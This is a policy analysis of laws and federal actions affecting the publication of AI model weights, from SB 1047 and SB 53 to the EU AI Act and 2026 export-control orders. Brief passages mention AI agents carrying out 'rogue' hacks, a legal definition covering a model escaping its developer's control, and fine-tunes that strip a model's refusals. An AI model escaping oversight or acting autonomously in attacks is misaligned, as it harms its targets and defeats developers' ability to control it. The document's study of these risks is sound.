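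Mowshowitz also says that nobody has suggested anything better than reasonable care. In his view the alternatives are strict liability, a rigid checklist, or a government decision on each model before release. He leaves out a safe harbour, which would not require official permission. The bill's early exemption for models without hazardous abilities was close to a safe harbour, but it failed because developers had to claim it before training. Legislators could have let developers claim it at the end of training instead of removing it.

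The bill's final text met the objections about prison, shutdown and small builders, and greatly weakened the claim that developers had to prove their models safe. It did not specify which precautions would be enough for the developer of a powerful open model.

### Newsom's veto

After the legislature passed the bill, opponents continued to argue that it would harm open models. *Open Letter*, a petition to Newsom, said that the bill would stifle open-source development. Mozilla told Roll Call that the wording would probably have shut out those who build on open source, from Meta to nonprofits. In its briefing *Regulating the Future* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn also expected the bill's requirements to affect open-source models. This is some evidence that lawyers took the risk seriously, but the firm did not predict that developers would stop publishing weights.

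Newsom expressed a similar concern before making his decision. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he told a technology conference on September 17 that California dominated AI and he didn't want to lose that position. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, he was worried about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community".

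The governor vetoed the bill twelve days later, objecting mainly that it chose which models to regulate by their size and cost (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a false sense of security while holding back useful innovation. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic tasks if a large system performed them, and that it did not rest on enough evidence about how AI was developing. He did not give the bill's effect on open models as a reason for the veto.

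Ng called the veto a win for open source in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. The veto removed the threat he saw in the bill, and Newsom's earlier remarks make it likely that concern about open models had some influence on the decision. Those remarks are evidence of what worried the governor, but they don't show what Meta or any other developer would have done if the bill had become law.

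Newsom's criticism could also have led to a law stricter on open models. SB 1047's high thresholds exempted every open-weight model then available, while a law based on danger alone might have covered some of them. Newsom seemed to prefer rules that took account of how people use AI, which is closer to Howard's and Ng's approaches. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objects that nobody can enforce such rules on the users of an unsafely developed model. His objection is strongest for published weights, which the developer no longer controls. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025, kept a computing threshold.

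## What laws passed since then require of those who publish weights

Since the veto of SB 1047, California and New York have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful models disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law imposes a general duty of reasonable care or bans risky releases. The European Union's AI Act is stricter, requiring developers to reduce the risks of such models, including those with published weights. Narrower laws on defective products and AI-generated images affect many more of the people who publish weights.

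### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

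Few open-weight models come near this threshold, which is the same number of operations as in SB 1047. By the 6ND rule, a model that uses 42 billion weights at a time, as Muse Spark Open does, would cross it only after training on about 400 trillion tokens, though the law also counts the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model should not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the startup itself has used.

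The law treats publishing weights as deployment, which includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A large frontier developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and reviews the results before it releases a model;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of any part outside evaluators played in them, by the time it releases the model;
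- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A smaller frontier developer must report incidents too, but its release report needs to cover only basic matters such as the model's intended uses. The law's fines apply only to large frontier developers. A startup with little revenue could therefore publish the weights of a very powerful model without assessing its risks and face no penalty under SB 53.

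A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

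This definition leaves out some of the misuse that worries critics of open weights. The blackout in the SB 1047 example caused $600 million in damage, which is below SB 53's threshold. If the stranger closely directed the attack, the attack also would not meet the requirement that the model act without human oversight.

SB 53 does not prohibit any release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the July 2025 version in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and called the bill's approach "light-touch" because developers would choose their own safety standards. That version would have required a developer to explain its reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The committee also wanted annual outside audits from 2030. Neither is in the enacted law. Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators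 weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

Large developers must follow their own frameworks. Meta's framework allows it to release a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate, so publishing a covered model's weights without those safeguards would break the law. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the SB 1047 example, the fine could have reached $20 million, plus damages. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

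Some duties are hard to apply to weights a developer no longer controls. The framework must explain how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, but Meta can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. The 15-day period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, which suggests the developer doesn't have to watch every copy. The law is also unclear on whether a heavily modified copy still counts as the developer's model, in which case the developer would have to report its incidents.

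Gaps in the law can affect closed models too. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's agents, which Wiener regards as a mistake. The law requires developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

Because SB 53 leaves negligence law in place, a victim could use a developer's published framework as evidence of what the company knew and had promised to do. The legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That finding creates no duty, but a plaintiff might well quote it.

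### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

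Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended law, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. They also removed the rule on distilled models, since the final act adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

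The amendments also changed which companies count as large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the test is now a company's revenue instead of its spending on computation. An open-weight startup that raises billions for training but earns little would therefore no longer count as a large developer.

Large developers in New York must publish a framework and release reports much like California's, and the definition of catastrophic risk is the same. But they have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

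Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Hochul's memo on the agreed amendments. According to the memo, if a developer reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified, the report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This allowance is sensible for published weights, but the memo refers to a report, "if any", so it does not settle when a developer has to file one.

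### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers far more open-weight models than either state law, and it applies to any developer that supplies a model in the EU, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. INTELLECT-1 falls just below the compute threshold, while Olmo 3 32B and Apertus are well above it.

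The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model.

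Under the guidelines, a model with downloadable weights does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts it above a certain number of users. Meta's Muse Glimmer could qualify because it has a standard open-source licence. A new model released under Llama 2's licence would not, because that licence sets a limit of 700 million monthly users.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. The act's definition of systemic risk covers significant effects on the EU market that result from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

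Meta used nearly four times the threshold amount of computation to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴, about 3% below the threshold, a gap well within the error of such an estimate. The Commission also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, which is especially hard for outsiders to estimate. DeepSeek knows its own figures, but a builder choosing a base model may not be able to tell which rules its supplier has to follow.

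A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These requirements are much closer to a duty of care than anything in SB 53, because a developer cannot meet the duty to reduce risks just by describing them.

The act does not specify how much risk may remain when a developer publishes the weights, or whether safeguards that users can remove count as reducing that risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to protect weights from theft only until they publish them. It mostly leaves developers to set and justify their own limits on risk.

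This vagueness could matter more than New York's or California's because the penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, and if its total revenue were that much every quarter, its maximum fine would be about $7.1 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

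Builders who modify someone else's model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The model in the earlier example has 30 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would pass that limit only by training it on more than about 5 trillion more. The fine-tune in that example used 100 million. If modifiers can't find out how much computation the original took, they can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. Even above the limit, a modifier of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes.

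The rule is clear enough that fine-tuners can work out how it applies to them before they start. Like SB 1047, it leaves nearly all the responsibility for a base model with the company that published it. It also shares a weakness with that bill, because a cheap fine-tune can remove a model's refusals.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person can win compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, the date by which EU countries must write it into national law.

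The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. The directive does not define a very large harm or cap compensation. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. That would help a claimant who could not explain why a model with billions of weights behaved as it did.

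Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model and shares it for free would normally be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a product and sells it, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model.

It is much harder to tell whether the exemption covers a company like Meta. The directive's preamble treats software as commercial if the supplier provides it in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility. Neither description neatly fits Meta, which gives open weights away to strengthen a business that earns its money elsewhere. Muse Spark Open also has limited commercial terms, so a court might not regard it as free and open-source software. The exemption is therefore uncertain for the large developers that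 supply base models, while most volunteers can be fairly confident that it covers them.

Even a commercial developer would have good defences against claims over misuse. It is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer under the law. A developer may be liable for failing to provide a safety update, but not for a user's failure to install one.

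A criminal's contribution to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability if the original product was also defective. Courts will have to decide whether a model is defective if users can easily remove its refusals. A person is entitled to expect a certain level of safety from a product, but nobody yet knows what that level is for downloadable weights.

The Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025. Claims that a developer was careless, rather than that its product was defective, still depend on each country's own law.

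### Labels on AI-generated images, video and audio

California's AI Transparency Act addresses deception rather than catastrophe. It requires those who make AI systems available to the public to put a hidden label identifying the provider and the system in the images, video and audio that the systems generate. Text is exempt, so the act matters most to suppliers of image generators, such as Black Forest Labs, which developed FLUX.1-dev.

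When the act took effect on August 2, 2026, it covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold on September 30, when it became law and took effect immediately (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). A student who publishes a fine-tuned image generator now has the same labelling duty as Google. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking labels, though SB 1000 lets them refer users to someone else's tool.

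According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the label must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the whole duty applies only as far as technically feasible. People who have a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop producing a label, or delete the part of the program that adds one. A court could excuse publishers of weights because no label would last, or it could expect them to use the best method available even if a skilled user could defeat it.

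The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider is in violation counts separately. A provider that left a non-compliant image generator online for a year could owe about $1.8 million, which is more than the maximum penalty one of the world's largest AI companies would face for a single violation of SB 53.

Open-source groups objected mainly to what the law required of providers when other people changed their systems. The original act, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, required a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had removed a system's ability to add labels. An early version of SB 1000 kept this duty and cut the time to 72 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs asked legislators to remove the duty. They argued that open-source licences are deliberately permanent, so that people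 can build on a project without fear that its author will withdraw permission.

Kühn (2026) disputed this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software nonprofit, in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He pointed out that permissive licences such as MIT allow a distributor to add terms, and that the GPL, a stricter family of licences, ends automatically when someone breaks its conditions. He also argued that none of the widely used AI systems are open source.

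Kühn shows that a developer could write a compliant licence for a new model, but his argument is less reassuring for people who already hold a model under a permanent licence without such terms. Black Forest Labs, for example, had published a faster image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0. The model may not count as open source under a definition that requires information about training data, but builders still rely on its licence being permanent.

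WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, wanted to keep the duty to terminate licences. In a letter to the bill's author, it argued that labels often disappear after a system leaves its developer's control, and that termination was the only way to stop a licensee who removed them.

The June draft had already limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and stated that providers did not have to monitor anyone, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The enacted law eases the duty further by giving providers a choice. Within 72 hours of learning of a violation, they must either terminate the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must inform the attorney general.

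This met the main objection without letting licensees ignore the law. Black Forest Labs can leave a permanent licence in force, and the state can pursue the person who removed the label. WITNESS's concern remains when nobody can identify that person, as will often happen with models that anyone can download anonymously.

From January 1, 2027, hosting sites have a separate duty not to knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required labels, under an earlier amendment described by the California Legislature. SB 1000 did not change this rule, but it greatly increased the number of models the rule covers by removing the threshold of a million users. Hugging Face can't test every image generator among its three million models. It could wait for complaints and act on those, or refuse whole categories of uploads to be safe. The law does not define how much a host must know about a model to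 be offering it "knowingly", and the answer will affect small developers who depend on the site.

### Duties that depend on knowledge and control

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, led to a similar dispute. It requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Slater explains that this makes sense for Apple or Microsoft, but that volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for their code after others had built it into other products.

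Legislators responded with AB 1856, which exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 0, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026). It would become law unless Newsom vetoed it by September 30. The digital rights group EFF had welcomed the exemption but opposed provisions that would have made browsers and websites collect ages as well. Legislators removed those provisions before the final votes.

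The two disputes produced different kinds of exemption. AB 1856 exempts people based on the licence they use, regardless of what they know about their users. SB 1000 has no licence-based exemption, but requires a provider to act only when it knows that an identifiable person has broken the rules. Slater prefers duties based on what someone knows and controls, and does not think openness should be a general exemption from regulation.

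His principle works well for duties that apply after release, because a law requiring Meta to control strangers' copies would amount to a ban on publishing weights. But it has two weaknesses. Developers choose to give up control when they publish, so excusing everyone who lacks control could reward the riskier decision. A duty that depends on knowledge can also encourage people not to look for problems. Neither objection applies to testing before release, when the developer has complete control of the model and is best placed to learn what it can do.

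Slater also warns that open-source developers need legal and technical expertise to win such changes. Unlike GitHub and Mozilla, the maintainer of a small model usually lacks the resources to follow every bill in Sacramento.

### Bills on liability for very large harms

As introduced in 2026, Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harm if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

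Such a law would largely remove the fear of lawsuits that critics think would stop open releases. To get this protection, a developer would only have to make disclosures, even if its reports showed that it had been careless. Like the safe harbour in the earlier example of two models, the law could protect the release of a dangerous model as well as a useful one, unless a court found that releasing the dangerous one was reckless.

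A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, takes the opposite approach and would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, from Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley, would let people sue over defective AI products under federal law. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish specified information about the models.

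Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set federal rules and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Ordinary negligence law might survive because it does not specifically regulate AI. Developers would then lose some fairly clear state duties but still have the vague duty that negligence law imposes, unless Congress replaced that too.

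Outside audits may offer a middle course. California joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state-recognised system for auditing AI when it passed AB 1405 and SB 813, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Even without that defence, a developer that passed a demanding audit before publishing its weights would have better evidence of reasonable care than one that relied on its own tests.

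The table separates duties to disclose information, duties to take precautions, and liability for the outcome. It includes American negligence law for comparison.

| Law | Disclosure | Care | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework, release reports, incidents | Follow its own framework | No liability |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Follow its own framework | No liability |
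| EU AI Act, exempt open-source models | Summary of training data | Copyright policy | No liability |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Full documentation, notification, incidents | Test the model, reduce risks, prevent theft | No liability |
| Product Liability Directive | Evidence, if a court orders it | None | Compensation for harm from a defect |
| AI Transparency Act | Labels and notices to licensees | Act on known violations | No liability |
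| American negligence law | None in general | Reasonable care | Compensation if carelessness causes harm |

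## Federal powers over model weights and the uncertainty they create

A developer about to publish weights has to predict what federal officials will do as well as what a court might later decide. A court applying negligence law judges the developer's conduct after someone has suffered harm, but the Commerce Department can use export law to demand a licence before any harm occurs, in a private letter that takes effect immediately. The department used this power against two closed Anthropic models in June 2026, but federal officials have so far been more lenient with American open-weight models.

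### Why earlier rules exempted open weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

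Anything posted on a public website reaches foreigners, so without an exception even a scientific paper might need an export licence. Section 734.7 of the regulations therefore excludes published information and software, roughly meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. Weights under a standard open-source licence seem to fit this exception well. A licence that limits who may receive copies could create doubt.

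In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first export rule on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad on chips under American export controls. The rule exempted open weights, which nobody can stop from spreading once they are published, as Tech Policy Press notes. Companies had to compare their closed models with published ones to find out whether they needed a licence, according to the National Law Review. A stronger open release could therefore have removed the licence requirement for some closed models.

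BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with the rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as repealed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of not enforcing it. Such a policy would give developers less security than repeal, because officials could reverse it without writing a new rule.

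### The June 2026 order

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

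The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

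Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. BIS had often sent chip companies letters imposing licence requirements, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

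Neither ground fit the order well. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The order also treated use of a hosted model as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally was not one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

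Commerce might argue that access to a model amounts to an export because foreign rivals can distil the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument doubtful because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a machine-readable program as an export, even though an expert could work out some of the program's source code from it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. On June 26 Commerce let selected partners use Mythos, and it withdrew all the controls about three weeks after imposing them. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems.

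### What those grounds would mean for a release of weights

Commerce would have a stronger argument against a developer about to publish weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A foreigner who downloads them receives the whole model, so Commerce would not need to argue that sending prompts to a distant server is an export.

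The developer's best defence would be the exception for published information. Once published, the weights would probably fall outside the regulations. If Commerce's letter arrived before publication, the developer could argue that it is free to publish its own technology, while Commerce could reply that the weights were still unpublished at that point. No court has decided how the exception applies in that situation.

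This gives developers a reason to publish without warning. Meta's 66-day delay with Muse Spark 1.2, for example, would have given officials plenty of time to send a letter. A developer that shares dangerous test results with the government before release also gives officials a reason to intervene. Developers who fear an arbitrary order may therefore consult the government less, even though early consultation would do the most for safety.

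If officials block a release, the developer earns nothing from it but has no damages to pay, as it might after a lawsuit. In the earlier example, publishing a model was worth $8 million to its developer, which spent $2 million on care. Leaving lawsuits aside, a 20% chance that officials would block publication would cut the developer's expected profit from $6 million to $4.4 million, so it would still try to publish. It would give up only if the chance exceeded 75%. The threat matters more when a developer is deciding whether to spend millions training a model that it intends to give away.

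The June order also gives little support to the critics' argument when a developer is choosing between publishing weights and selling access. Anthropic lost weeks of business because it could turn off access. A developer that had already published its weights could not have obeyed such an order, so keeping weights private may expose a company to more interference after release.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that private letters leave other companies guessing what the government considers dangerous. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds. Developers would then know before training a model whether they will need permission, much as a clear safety test would make negligence law more predictable. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed letting the government block dangerous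 models on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

In August the White House completed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.

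That statement is only partly reassuring, because a developer most needs to know what officials may do before release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so most developers cannot check its wording. There is also no sign that it limits Commerce's power to send another letter. Even a voluntary process can put pressure on a company. In June another developer initially limited its new models to selected partners because the government asked it to.

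The exemption shows that the administration was not trying to stop American companies from publishing weights. Some people think the administration was too permissive. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

Congress was also considering very different policies. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and some of their precursors, according to the magazine Reason. The act has not become law. Even a small chance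 that it will could discourage a company from starting a large open-weight project, but a pause would stop the development of closed models too, so the act gives developers little reason to keep weights private.

### Options against Chinese open models

Federal officials have considered much tougher treatment of Chinese models. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules to keep Chinese open-source models out of American supply chains, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The White House also considered an executive order that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any resulting breach. Kimi K3's release in July 2026 helped supporters of restrictions regain influence, and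 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

Another option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access to a company's models, but the case of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, suggests a weaker effect. The United States added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, yet the American startup Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on its weights that year. A listing may still deter large companies and hosting services, which have more to lose if they misread the law.

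The table shows how the main options would affect an American builder who already has a copy of a Chinese model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the position in mid-October, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the November chip rule.

| Measure | Effect on the builder | Latest known position |
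|---|---|---|
| Put the developer on the Entity List | Unclear, but probably little if the builder only uses the copy | Z.ai listed; no listings over distillation by mid-October |
| Issue a security warning | No legal effect, but customers may object | September advisory on distillation |
| Make American hosts liable | May have to run the model itself or find a foreign host | Considered in 2025 but not adopted |
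| Bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Must replace the model in that work | House committees recommended this in November |
| Restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | None now, but new models may arrive later or be weaker | In force since November 19 |

In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting abilities from American models on a huge scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies advised organisations on how to limit this extraction, which is different from telling Americans to stop using Chinese weights.

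Two House committees went further on November 20, making twelve recommendations after investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor used Chinese models. The recommendations also include an American open-weight initiative and a list of the AI components in each product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They have no legal force, and at the start of December 2026 there was still no general federal ban on downloading or using Chinese weights.

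Officials may be able to discourage the use of model weights without banning them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that they would do this with vague warnings: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He added that too much risk would scare off the big cloud companies and push startups towards less reputable hosts. His prediction doesn't show that officials intend to do this.

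### Losing American releases or access to Chinese ones

If American developers stopped publishing model weights, builders could legally keep using their existing copies or move to new Chinese models, so most would feel the loss only gradually.

A ban on using Chinese models could affect products immediately. An American company that had fine-tuned Qwen on its own customer records would still have the weights but might no longer be allowed to use them. It would then have to choose another base model, repeat the fine-tuning and test the product again. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that replacing a model can take months. Some companies would first have to find out that they were using a Chinese model, because people rename derivatives and build them into other products.

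An American ban would put American startups at a disadvantage, because developers in other countries could keep using the same weights. It would also be hard to enforce against someone running a model privately. Cloud companies, banks and government contractors would probably obey, but criminals would have little reason to. China could also cut off access to new models, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones.

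### The July letter and the security case

In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than 200 others responded to these proposals with a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models. Many of the signers stood to lose from such restrictions. Nvidia and Microsoft profit when people run open models, including Chinese ones, and hosting liability would have fallen on cloud companies such as Microsoft. Meta competes with Alibaba for builders, but it was about to start publishing weights again, so it had reason to oppose restrictions on open models in general.

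The Decoder points out that restrictions would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap Chinese competitors. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban for this reason. Amodei replied in July that Anthropic had never advocated one and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good.

The House committees' strongest evidence concerns cyberattacks. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could by itself build complete attacks on software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer may compete with Z.ai, but the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology also rated the model the most capable open-weight model yet in cyber skills. The committees say that someone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They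 also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

This is good evidence that some published weights are dangerous, but weaker evidence for banning their use in America. A ban would not have stopped the attacker in South Korea and would have denied American defenders the same models. The committees' other concern, that a Chinese model might behave in harmful ways that tests miss, is a better argument for restrictions. Keeping such models out of power stations and federal systems would reduce that danger even if everyone else still used them.

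Controls on American weights would do little good after publication, and would work best if no foreign model offered the same abilities. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access. Another predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would move users around the world to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Both objections are strong for an ordinary model but weaker for an American model far more dangerous than anything already public, because stopping its release would keep a new ability away from attackers, at least until a foreign developer caught up.

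### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution could limit the government's power to require a licence to publish. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government classified strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or adequate court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government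 relaxed its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

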